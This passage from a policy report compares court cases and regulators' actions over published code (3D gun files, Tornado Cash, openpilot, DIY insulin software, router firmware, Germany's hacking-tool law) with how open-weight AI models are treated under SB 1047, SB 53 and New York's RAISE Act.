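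The court did not decide whether New Jersey's law would survive if gun files were speech, so Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* goes too far when it says the court confirmed that states may restrict the sharing of such files. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as partly good news for technology companies, since a third appeals court now accepts that code can be speech. New Jersey has had its criminal ban for eight years, and no appeals court has decided whether it violates the right to free speech.

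The Supreme Court may still take the case. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond to the petition, but the Court asked for a response, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) shows that the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The Court turns down most petitions, including many where it asked for a response.

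### California's suit over free gun designs

A week before the New Jersey ruling, California sued the Gatalog Foundation and CTRLPew, which help people find and print gun designs. The California Attorney General's *Ghost Gun Crackdown* (2026) accuses them of unlawfully distributing code for guns and banned accessories to people without a manufacturing licence. The files were free and covered more than 150 designs, according to 3D Printing Industry's *From Download to Deadly*. State investigators downloaded one design in California, printed it in about seven and a half hours and assembled a working handgun in another hour, using parts anyone can buy.

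Alexander Holladay, who runs CTRLPew, countersued in federal court in Florida, where he lives. He argues that California cannot police what a Floridian publishes for other Floridians, and that his designs are digital sculptures full of jokes and political satire. He also says a design file cannot operate a printer until someone has run it through other software and made several choices. On 27 February the court refused him temporary protection. It adopted the Third Circuit's test and found that he, too, had not supplied enough facts to apply it.

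AmmoLand's *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech* (2026) reports that Holladay has stopped publishing new designs for fear of liability. The claim is believable because California is seeking millions of dollars in penalties from his company, though the outlet is sympathetic to him and he needs to show harm to win. If the claim is true, a state law on published files has deterred publication well beyond the state's borders.

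### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a service on the Ethereum blockchain that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot trace who withdrew what. It runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain. In 2020 the developers gave up the power to change or delete the main ones. In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury said that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder more than $7 billion.

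The Tornado Cash sanctions targeted money laundering, and Treasury did not expressly forbid publishing the source code. GitHub removed the code anyway and suspended the developers' accounts. About five weeks later, Treasury explained that Americans could legally copy the code, discuss it and post it online, and GitHub restored it. GitHub had gone further than the government says it required. Companies that host Chinese open models might do the same if Washington sanctioned the labs that make them.

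Six users challenged the sanctions on Tornado Cash in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled for them. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The court held that a smart contract nobody can alter is not property, because nobody can own it or keep anyone else from using it. It did not decide any free-speech question. The contracts kept running throughout the sanctions, which Treasury lifted in March 2025.

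One could try the same argument for weights that thousands of people have already copied, since the original developer can no longer stop anyone from using them. But a sanctions order could still name the laboratory and forbid Americans to pay it or work with it. Hosts may have a better defence in an exception to the same sanctions law, which stops the president from using that law to block imports of "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 courts relied partly on that exception to stop the first attempt to ban TikTok. No court is known to have decided whether weights count as informational materials.

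The government also prosecuted Roman Storm, a founder of Tornado Cash, on three conspiracy charges: money laundering, sanctions violations and running an unlicensed money-transmitting business. His lawyers said he had only published software he could not control. Prosecutors replied that he and his partners ran a website for the service, profited from it and knew that criminals were using it. The trial judge refused to dismiss the charges on free-speech grounds, reasoning, like the court in the DVD case, that what code does is not speech. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two. As of March 2026, the judge had not ruled on his request for an acquittal, and prosecutors wanted to retry him on the other two charges.

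Among AI developers, the Storm case mostly matters to those who keep running a service after they publish the code. A company that posts weights and also hosts the model has customers, income and logs, any of which a prosecutor could use. A prosecutor would find it harder to argue that someone who only uploads a file is operating a business.

### The cases compared

| Case | Purpose of the rule | Did it restrict publication itself? | Outcome |
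|---|---|---|---|
| PGP investigation | Keep strong encryption from foreigners | Possibly, if posting was an export | No charges |
| Bernstein | Keep strong encryption from foreigners | Yes, a licence came first | Publisher won, but the court withdrew the opinion |
| Junger | Keep strong encryption from foreigners | Yes, in electronic form | Source code is protected; no ruling on the rules themselves |
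| Corley | Prevent film piracy | Yes, including knowing links | Injunction stands |
| Defense Distributed and the State Department | Keep weapons technology from foreigners | Yes | Settlement blocked; ready-to-print files still need a licence |
| Defense Distributed and New Jersey | Keep untraceable guns out of the state | Yes, to unlicensed people there | Company lost; Supreme Court petition pending |
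| California and CTRLPew | Keep untraceable guns out of the state | Yes, to unlicensed people there | Undecided |
| Tornado Cash sanctions | Stop money laundering | No, according to Treasury | Unlawful as applied to unalterable contracts; delisted |
| Roman Storm | License money transmitters and stop laundering | No, prosecutors charged him over a service | Guilty on one charge of three |

Academics writing for other programmers did best in these cases, and publishers did worst when they had posted a tool with one main use, which a legislature had outlawed. General-purpose models do not fit either description well. Legal action never removed a file that had already spread, but it did make some files harder to find and some publishers more careful. That has some value for a regulator who mainly wants to deter casual misuse.

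### Whether weights are speech

An open-weight release usually includes a technical paper and the source code for running the model. People read both, so they have a good claim to protection as speech. The claim is less clear for the weights, because the training process sets these numbers automatically and no one writes them to express an idea. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and nobody can learn what information the model contains by reading through them as a programmer reads source code. No court is known to have settled whether weights count as speech.

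Krause's opinion would help a government lawyer argue that model weights are not protected speech. In an ordinary download, the user loads the weights into a program and asks the model to do something, so the file is used to direct a machine. Krause rejects the argument that a file is speech just because it contains information. Courts have held that aeronautical charts, though full of facts, are more like a compass than a book because pilots use them as tools. She also observes that a law against distributing computer viruses does not violate the First Amendment merely because viruses are code. A model that can write a virus is not itself a virus, but the comparison would appeal to a judge worried about hacking.

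Because the opinion's test depends on facts, a developer could strengthen its case with evidence that researchers study weights directly. They measure how a model represents a concept, change some of the weights to see what happens, and publish the altered version so that others can check the result. Quite similar evidence about cryptographers persuaded the Bernstein majority. The DVD ruling also helps, since it extended protection to object code, which hardly anyone reads. A university group releasing weights alongside a paper would have the strongest case, and a company offering a cheap replacement for a rival's coding assistant would have a weaker one.

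Blackman and Flores argue more broadly that judges should not withhold protection from a medium because it is technically unfamiliar, and point out that the Supreme Court has protected films, the internet and video games. They want courts to treat communicative code as speech and to consider what it does only when judging the restriction. They also call gun files "mere information stores" that make nothing until someone adds software, equipment and judgement. Model weights on a hard drive also do nothing until someone runs them, but this argument seems weak for models because free programs now let people run downloaded weights with a few clicks, and the court in the DVD case said that a brief human step of that kind does not turn a function into speech.

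A model also produces text that people read. Junger's comparison with a musical score could be adapted to a piano roll, which almost nobody can read but which produces music when played. Developers choose how a model should answer, so part of its output reflects their decisions. But unlike the person who punches a tune into a piano roll, a developer doesn't know what most users will ask or how the model will reply. Some replies will be working programs rather than opinions. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves that choice to an AI system.

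Courts would probably find that the First Amendment covers at least some releases of model weights, especially for research, but the developer could still lose. An order based on what a model can do, such as helping to build a weapon, would look content-neutral, and the government would have a better reason for it than preventing film piracy, as in the DVD decryption cases.

The developer's best reply would be that the restriction covers too much. DeCSS and the Liberator files each did essentially one thing, but banning a general-purpose model also takes it away from hospitals, students and programmers who use it harmlessly. New Jersey's phrase "may be used" survived a vagueness challenge because the statute covers only design files that can program a printer to make a gun. The same phrase in a law on AI models would cover nearly every capable model, so legislators would need a measurable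 risk threshold.

The government would also have a timing problem, because an order is most useful before publication, when it most resembles the licensing system the Bernstein panel rejected. Before allowing an order at that stage, a court would want strong evidence of danger, clear standards for the official issuing it and a quick route to a judge. An order issued after publication would meet much less suspicion from the court but would lose most of its effect.

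## Product-safety regulators and open-source code

Regulators of cars, medical devices and Wi-Fi routers have all dealt with free software that changes how a physical product behaves. These cases are closer to AI safety law than most of the speech cases, because officials were applying general safety or technical rules and seldom objected to publication itself. There is no public record that any of the three American agencies involved ordered anyone to take open-source code offline. Germany went further with a criminal law on hacking tools, which drove some publishers away before any court had interpreted it.

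### Comma.ai's cancelled driving kit

In September 2016 George Hotz, a well-known hacker, announced that his start-up, Comma.ai, planned to begin selling a $999 kit called the Comma One before the end of the year. The kit would let some Hondas steer within their lane and keep their distance from the car in front while the driver kept watching the road.

American law did not require Comma.ai to get approval first. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can instead order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. Five weeks before it wrote to Hotz, NHTSA (2016) signed a bulletin saying that it counted software, including after-market updates, as motor vehicle equipment. It also said that a software hazard counts as a defect once engineers know its cause, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

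On 27 October NHTSA sent Comma.ai a special order, a formal demand for information. *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (Tatarevic, 2016) reproduces the order's questions, which covered the roads and weather in which the kit would be safe, the tests behind Comma.ai's safety claims, and whether the kit blocked the rear-view mirror. Comma.ai had until 10 November to answer or risk a fine of $21,000 a day. *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit* (Crowe, 2016) quotes the letter, which "strongly encourage[d]" the company to delay sales until it could ensure that the product was safe. NHTSA thought some drivers were very likely to use the kit in ways its maker had not intended. According to Fortune (2016), the agency also warned that it could prohibit sales if it found the device defective.

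Hotz cancelled the kit the next day, complaining on Twitter that NHTSA had opened with threats and not attempted dialogue. Tatarevic thinks the company could have answered the questions in a day, and notes that the order didn't tell it to cancel. By the checks set out earlier, the regulator's letter very probably caused the withdrawal, since the timing fits and Hotz immediately blamed the letter. But he may have lost less than he claimed, because the kit replaced the rear-view mirror. That appeared to be illegal, so he might have had to redesign the kit anyway.

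On 30 November Comma.ai posted its driving software, openpilot, on GitHub with plans for building the hardware. Nextgov's *To Dodge Regulators, Self-Driving Car Startup Released All Its Code for Free* (2016) reports Hotz as saying that NHTSA regulates only physical products that are sold, and that open-source software is "a whole lot more like speech". He had not told the agency about the release. A disclaimer quoted in CNX Software's *Hack Autonomous Driving into Your Car with Open Source Hardware Comma Neo* called openpilot research software and "not a product". According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why Ex-Hacker George Hotz is Giving Away Self-Driving Software*, anyone could now assemble the system at home by spending about $700 on a phone and a custom-built box.

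NHTSA's letter therefore helped bring about an open release. Someone worried about road safety might consider that a bad result, because hobbyists were now building much the same system without a manufacturer to check their work.

Hotz's legal theory was also questionable, because the statute NHTSA enforces covers parts "manufactured or sold" to improve a vehicle. Giving software away therefore does not obviously put it out of the agency's reach. Comma.ai also resumed selling hardware, including devices that run openpilot. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (April 2025) lists Comma.ai, Ford and Nvidia among the companies that must report certain crashes.

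The order applies when a driver-assistance system was on at any time from 30 seconds before a crash until the crash ended. The company must report within five days of learning that someone died or went to hospital, that an air bag deployed, or that a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Learning this from a news story is enough to start the five-day period. The penalty can reach $27,874 per violation per day. Like SB 53, the order requires incident reports but doesn't stop the company from publishing its code, and openpilot is still on GitHub.

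### Home-built insulin dosing

Some people with diabetes build their own automated insulin systems. A glucose monitor sends readings to a program on a phone or small computer, which calculates how much insulin the person needs and adjusts the pump day and night. The best-known programs, including OpenAPS and Loop, are free and open source. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has generally approved the individual parts but has not tested or cleared them for use together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019).

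A company generally needs the FDA's permission before marketing a device of this kind. Many critics of AI laws fear this power, which NHTSA lacks. But a patient who downloads a program and connects it to her own pump is not marketing anything, and a volunteer who posts the code for free arguably isn't either.

On 17 May 2019, the FDA (2019) warned patients and doctors against unauthorised diabetes devices. It had received a report of a patient who survived an insulin overdose while using an unauthorised dosing system with an illegally marketed glucose monitor. The monitor used an unauthorised algorithm to convert the signal from an approved sensor into a glucose value, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019). So a company had sold at least one of the suspect parts, and the free dosing program may not have caused the overdose.

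In its press release, the FDA treated sellers and patients differently. It accused manufacturers of "illegally marketing" unauthorised devices, but said only that patients may choose to build such systems and may not fully understand the risks. It advised patients to consult their doctors and use reviewed products. It did not tell anyone to take code down. JDRF, a diabetes charity, called the warning "not unexpected" and said that a growing number of people had benefited from do-it-yourself systems.

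A nonprofit called Tidepool then sought FDA clearance for its own version of one of the programs, the open-source Loop app. It documented and tested this version, applied in late 2020, and received clearance for Tidepool Loop in January 2023. Patients can still download the original Loop, which has no clearance. The two versions share much of their code, but if the cleared one has a fault, the FDA has a manufacturer to deal with.

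This arrangement suits open-source developers. They can publish whatever they like, and an organisation that wants doctors to prescribe the software can pay to prove that a particular version is safe. The FDA has not explained why it stopped at a warning, but one likely reason is that people who build these systems mostly risk their own health.

### TP-Link's locked routers

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits how strongly Wi-Fi routers may transmit so that they don't interfere with other equipment, such as airport weather radar on some 5 GHz channels. Countries set different limits, and manufacturers commonly build one router and adjust it for each country in software. Many owners replace the router's built-in software, or firmware, with free alternatives such as OpenWrt that offer more features or longer support.

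In March 2015 the FCC published security requirements for 5 GHz routers, to stop users from changing the approved radio settings. In its first guidance, it asked manufacturers how they prevented people from installing third-party firmware, and named one free firmware project as an example. After protests, the FCC revised the guidance that November and explained that it only wanted the radio settings protected.

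TP-Link, a large router maker, nevertheless blocked all third-party firmware. The settlement it later signed, quoted in Lunarsoft's *FCC forces TP-Link to support open source firmware on routers*, says its updates "precluded customer installation of third-party software, including open-source software". The company probably found it cheaper to lock everything than to separate the radio controls from the rest of the firmware.

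The FCC was investigating TP-Link for a different violation. Several of its routers had a setting that let American users exceed the approved power on certain 2.4 GHz channels, according to Benton's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*. In August 2016 the company agreed to pay $200,000, which CommLawBlog (2016) considers toward the high end for this kind of violation.

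The FCC also used the settlement to deal with the lockout. TP-Link promised to work with the open-source community and chip manufacturers on a way for customers to install other firmware. The digital rights group EFF reported that the company would have to allow this. That slightly overstates the promise, because TP-Link agreed only to work towards a solution.

Critics of regulation can fairly blame the FCC's requirements for the lockout. TP-Link probably would not have imposed it otherwise, and the first version of the guidance practically encouraged it. But the FCC was not trying to suppress open software, since it then negotiated for users' right to install it. A cloud company could similarly drop an open-weight model because a duty in the AI Act was unclear. The Commission could then clarify that the duty does not require this and press the company to restore the model.

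The free firmware stayed online throughout, but TP-Link's customers lost the ability to install it on equipment they owned. For many of them, this had the same effect as taking the firmware offline.

### Germany's law on hacking tools

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, in force since August 2007, applies to software whether or not anyone sells it. It punishes people who prepare certain computer crimes, such as spying on data, by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit them. The maximum sentence was originally one year in prison.

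Security professionals worried about the word "purpose", because they test networks with the same tools that criminals use to break in. John the Ripper, for example, guesses passwords, and an administrator can run it to find weak ones before an intruder does. If the purpose of a program included everything people could do with it, much of the profession's ordinary software would be illegal.

Some publishers closed their German sites without waiting to see how the law would be applied. The KisMAC project, which made a program for finding and testing wireless networks, closed its German website in 2007 and continued abroad. Phenoelit, a group of security researchers, also took down its German site. The magazine TecChannel instead filed a criminal complaint against the German government's information security office, which had promoted John the Ripper. *Hacker-Paragraph* (2007), by the law firm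 Feil Rechtsanwälte, describes the complaint, which does not seem to have led to charges.

Three constitutional complaints reached Germany's highest court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht. In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the judges declined to take them up but read the law narrowly. *Das BVerfG und § 202c StGB*, a presentation by the hacker association Chaos Computer Club (CCC), quotes the central passage. Somebody must have developed or modified the program intending to use it for the listed crimes, and that intention must have shown itself objectively. It is not enough that the program is suitable for committing them.

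Most of the complainants' tools therefore fell outside the law. For the tools it did cover, the complainants lacked the criminal intent that the offence also requires. A security tester who obtains malware to check a client's defences, with the client's agreement, also lacks that intent.

It is hard to say how often prosecutors have used the section, because German police statistics combine it with the main offences of spying on and intercepting data. In *Hackerparagraph § 202c StGB // Reality Check*, the lawyer Kerner announced a talk about an example from practice, which suggests there has been at least one case. No developer is known to have been convicted simply for publishing a tool with legitimate uses. But small projects also have reason to fear investigations and police searches, which experts had worried about too, according to *Evaluation des „Hackerparagraphen“* (2013), a text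 by the Bündnis 90/Die Grünen group in the German parliament.

Publishers lived with this uncertainty for 21 months, from August 2007 to May 2009. The German case is good evidence that a vaguely worded law on published tools can drive developers away without any prosecutions. It is also evidence that a court can repair much of the damage, though the developers who left had no obvious reason to return.

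Britain's offence of possessing a model "made or adapted for use" in creating child sexual abuse imagery raises the same question about purpose. A British court could adopt the German answer but would not have to. That answer would protect a company that trains a general-purpose model, even if the model can write malware, but not someone who fine-tunes the model to break into computers and advertises it to criminals.

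### Open-source software under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security standards for hardware and software sold or supplied in the course of business. Manufacturers must design their products securely and deal with vulnerabilities for as long as they support those products. Volunteers who publish code outside any commercial activity have no duties under the act.

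Between these two groups, the Act creates a category for the *open-source software steward*, an organisation, typically a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use but is not its manufacturer. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires a steward to adopt and document a cybersecurity policy. The policy must encourage secure development, proper handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting, and it may reflect the steward's legal and organisational arrangements.

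Stewards have fewer duties than manufacturers, but they must report vulnerabilities and cooperate with the authorities, according to guidance from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security. They cannot put the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, on the software they support. An authority can require a steward to correct a breach but cannot fine the steward.

The first duties began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must now report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, as NCSC's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), an Irish government page, confirms. The first report is due within 24 hours. On a literal reading, stewards do not have to report until 11 December 2027, when most of the Act begins to apply. Their reporting duty comes from Article 24, and the early start date covers Article 14, which is addressed to manufacturers. TechTarget's claim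 that stewards have had to report since September 2026 is therefore doubtful. The Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance in July, but it is not binding, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes.

There was no known action against a steward by late November, but eleven weeks is too short a period to show much. The AI Act's open-source exemption depends on a model's licence and no longer applies once the model is powerful enough. The Cyber Resilience Act instead bases duties on what an organisation does with the software, which is close to Slater's argument that duties should follow knowledge and control. A company that builds a paid product on somebody else's open-source library is responsible for the security of the whole product, including the library.

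It is unclear whether this law covers model weights. The law defines software as the part of an information system that consists of computer code, and a file of weights contains numbers rather than instructions. But the program that runs the model is code, so a company selling the program and the weights together would have a manufacturer's duties for the package.

### How far the comparison goes

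| Case | Whom the officials could act against | Strongest known step | The free code afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | The maker of car equipment | Demand for information, with a warning about sales | Published a month later and still available |
| Home-built insulin dosing | Companies marketing devices | Public safety warning | Still available; one version has clearance |
| TP-Link | The router maker | Fine and a promise to support other firmware | Available, but blocked on some routers |
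| Section 202c | Anyone making or distributing a tool | Criminal law with few known cases | Some projects left Germany |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers and, more lightly, stewards | Reporting duties | No known removals |

The three American agencies intervened when a company was selling a product or about to sell one. A seller has an address, customers and a product it can change, so officials know whom to contact and what to ask for. Germany's law was the only one that made distributing free software an offence, and only publishers there moved their projects abroad.

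Unlike an order to a developer, the FDA's warning was addressed to people who already had the software. If an open-weight model gave dangerous medical advice, warning hospitals would probably prevent more harm than ordering the developer to delete its files. But a warning works only on people who want to avoid the harm, as diabetics want to avoid an overdose. Someone using a model to plan a cyberattack would welcome the information that the model is good at planning them.

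Product regulators could also act on the hardware, since Openpilot needs a car and a dosing program needs a pump. In June 2019 Medtronic recalled some older insulin pumps because an outsider could send them commands by radio, the same weakness that many home builders relied on. The recall threatened the supply of pumps for home-built systems, though it did not cover the code. Models run on general-purpose computers, so they have no equivalent part to recall, although the largest ones need expensive hardware that most people can only rent from a cloud provider.

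The comparison is weakest on timing. NHTSA could wait for crash reports before acting, since driver-assistance systems tend to fail one car at a time. SB 53 and the AI Act's systemic-risk rules are meant to prevent disasters that could kill dozens of people or more in one event, so they place duties on the developer before anyone buys or uses the model, some as early as the training run.

Hotz's manoeuvre would therefore fail under either law, since both cover models that are given away, and giving such a model away would itself trigger the rules. In this respect the frontier-AI laws are stricter towards free software than the FDA has been, even though the FDA, unlike California, can keep a product off the market until it is satisfied.

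## How provisions on open weights changed in drafting

Legislators writing frontier-AI laws had to decide what to require of someone who cannot control a model after publishing it, and they changed several of those decisions during drafting.

California's SB 1047 changed the most. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and legislators amended it ten times between March and August. In late August, both houses passed the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

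### SB 1047's shutdown duty

SB 1047 required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a covered model before they began training it. An early definition of a full shutdown included all copies and derivative models on computers "within the custody, control, or possession of a person". Read literally, "a person" could be anyone, so a developer would have needed a way to stop a copy on a stranger's laptop. The clause would in effect have banned publishing any covered model.

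In the 5 June version, the California Legislature replaced "a person" with the original developer and the operators of large computing clusters. It also excluded models received under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated. An ordinary open licence, which anyone can accept, seems to fit that description. The California Chamber of Commerce still found the exclusion too hard to interpret, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June.

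The committee responded with a simpler definition, under which a developer had to be able to shut down only the derivatives, including unmodified copies, that it controlled. The committee assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain an "immutable kill switch". In the final text, the California Legislature applied the same limit to the original model. A company that published weights would have needed to be able to shut down its own copies, which any company can do, but not anyone else's.

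### Which models the bill covered, and who answered for modified ones

Until June, SB 1047 also covered models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP if their training compute was large enough that they could be expected to match a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26. The 5 June version covered only models above 10^26 FLOP and added a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million.

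This may have been the most valuable change for open developers. As training methods improve, developers need less compute each year to match a 2024 model, so the old test would have covered more open models over time. Kimi K3 would probably have met the old test, but the final wording would almost certainly exclude it.

Responsibility for modified copies was harder to settle. Before June, a modified copy remained a derivative of the original model no matter how much work someone else had put into it, so the original developer had to take precautions against people using it to cause a disaster. Under the 5 June version, a copy stopped being a derivative once someone fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the original model's training compute. The committee then replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, above which whoever did the fine-tuning became the responsible developer.

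The fixed threshold was easier to apply, but it was not always better for the original developer. For a model trained with exactly 10^26 FLOP, responsibility would have passed at 30% of the original compute instead of 25%. The two rules gave the same result at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and above that the fixed threshold released the original developer sooner.

Either way, the developer remained responsible for nearly every modified copy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against this much fine-tuning. It compared a leaked figure for GPT-4's training data, 13 trillion tokens, with OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, begin to change a model's behaviour. The second figure is about one 65-millionth of the first. The committee still kept the threshold but let a state body revise it from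 2027.

The final text added that the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million. This would have reassured small developers, though few of them could have reached 3 × 10^25 FLOP anyway. If 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $30 million, so the new condition would have mattered only once the price of computing fell by about two-thirds.

The legislature also put the $10 million figure in the definition of a derivative, apparently by mistake. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1,000 was not a derivative. Publishers could not have relied much on this, because the bill separately required them to test for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

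### From excluding danger to reasonable care

An early version let a developer avoid most duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. In the 5 June version, hazardous capabilities included those that appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model. A developer of open-weight models would have found it very hard to rule out every hazardous capability that an expert might draw out of a model.

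That version instead required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as not meaning full or practical certainty. The committee then removed the exemption. CalChamber had pointed out that developers were supposed to claim it before training, when there was no model to test. Removing it eliminated an unworkable test, but every developer of a covered model would then have had to assess the model's risks, including open developers who might otherwise have been exempt.

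The final version required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, where a court asks what a careful person would have done. A publisher who had tested thoroughly for misuse could have defended the release even if a stranger later used the model to cause a disaster. But a court might still have found that a careful developer would have kept that model private.

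The bill became stricter about release. The 5 June version told developers to "refrain from" putting a model into commercial, public or widespread use if an unreasonable risk remained. The committee thought this wording might only require developers to try their best, and replaced it with a clear prohibition. The final bill kept the prohibition and applied it to making a model available for "foreseeably public" use. Like the AI Act's duty to mitigate risks, the prohibition could have forced a company to keep weights private if its safeguards worked only on a hosted service.

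The committee's amendments made the bill stricter for a time. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The committee denied that the bill created a state licensing system. This was strictly true, but the state would have accredited the auditors, and a developer could not have released a covered model without a certificate. According to its official summary, the final bill would instead have required an independent audit every year from 2026.

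### The Frontier Model Division and penalties before harm

The 5 June version would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. Developers would have had to send it certifications under penalty of perjury and follow all of its relevant guidance, along with industry best practices. The requirement to follow guidance could have been a serious problem for open-weight developers if the division had written it assuming that every company monitors its users.

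The committee moved the Division to another agency and placed it under a five-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community. It also reduced the duty to implement guidance to a duty to consider it. The final bill dropped the Division. Developers would have sent statements of compliance to the Attorney General, and the Government Operations Agency would have written regulations, subject to the board's approval. The agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the $100 million cost condition, so officials could not have extended the bill to cheap open models on their own.

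Under the June draft, a developer could still face a civil penalty for breaking the rules even if nobody had been hurt. The maximum was 10% of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the weights deleted, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The final bill extended that condition to the main penalties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (July 2025), a bill analysis, describes them as applying to developers whose models caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The percentages now applied only to the cost of computing. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first offence was $10 million. A publisher would not have owed this penalty just for releasing weights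 with incomplete paperwork. But the Attorney General could also have sought an injunction, which the analysis lists separately and does not tie to harm. An injunction could have mattered more than the fine to a developer about to publish a model.

### The public argument and the veto

Opponents focused on the bill's shutdown and liability provisions. CalChamber argued that developers could be liable for downstream uses "over which they have no control", which would make it harder to open-source their models. Yaël Ossowski of the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, objected to an "unprecedented liability standard" for open-source developers. Meta, then the leading American publisher of open weights, opposed the bill and said it would discourage open releases. Among investors, Y Combinator criticized the shutdown duty as a de facto ban, and Andreessen Horowitz predicted a chilling effect.

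The objection to the shutdown duty was based on a fair reading of the early definition, but it no longer applied to the final text. Consumer Watchdog, which supported the bill, could accurately say that open-source models would not face an emergency shutdown. The complaint about liability was still partly valid in August, because the original developer had to consider what others might do with modified copies. Wiener made several of the August changes after Anthropic asked for them in July. The company wanted the Division removed and enforcement focused on actual or imminent harm.

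In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or handled sensitive data, and said regulation should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. He worried about curtailing innovation, but did not cite open weights as a reason for the veto. A bill that answered his first objection by covering smaller models could have reached many more open developers than SB 1047.

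### What SB 53 left out

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped SB 1047's shutdown duty, its prohibition on risky releases and its Board of Frontier Models. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that developers should disclose whether they could shut a model down. It limited the proposal to models the developer still controlled, because open-weight models "cannot be fully shut down under any circumstance". By September the committee's summary of the bill did not include this disclosure.

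The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and dated 11 September, lists changes legislators made "to address opposition concerns". One of them probably mattered more to open developers than the shutdown clause. Under the July version, a company that had trained one model above 10^26 FLOP would have had to publish a transparency report for its smaller models too, unless its safety protocol excluded them as posing no material catastrophic risk. The September version required reports only for models above the threshold. A company like OpenAI could therefore keep its largest models closed and release a smaller open model such as gpt-oss-120b without a report under SB 53.

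Legislators also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. The July version included any unauthorised modification of a model's weights, even if it hurt nobody, which might have covered thousands of users stripping safeguards in breach of a licence. Legislators later added the requirement that the modification result in death or bodily injury.

Later amendments removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers, leaving the Department of Technology to make recommendations. They dropped the independent audits planned from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, but gave developers below it some lighter duties that the July version did not impose on them.

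CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the trade group TechNet still opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. They asked legislators to specify that a developer's obligations end when an unaffiliated party substantially modifies the developer's model, and to be clearer about open-source models. The bill became law without that clarification.

The same groups also objected that the bill put lighter duties on small developers, citing DeepSeek as proof that such companies can build powerful models. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so meeting this objection would have brought more developers of open-weight models under the law's heavier duties. Anthropic supported SB 53 and preferred the bill's disclosure rules to the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates."

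### The RAISE Act's ban on risky deployment

The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban covered open releases because the bill defined deployment as broadly as SB 53 does. The ban raised the same difficulty as SB 1047's prohibition.

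Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the general ban on releasing risky models, though a developer still has to explain how it manages severe risks. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

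The definition of a large developer also changed, from a threshold of $100 million spent on training compute in the June version to one based on annual revenue in the amended law. A well-funded start-up that gives its models away could spend $100 million on training but earn very little, and it would now avoid the heavier duties.

Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, and Hochul presented the result as a common standard with California, whose SB 53 had no such ban. That explains why the ban was removed, but it does not show that anyone removed it to protect open weights.

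### The AI Act's open-source exemption

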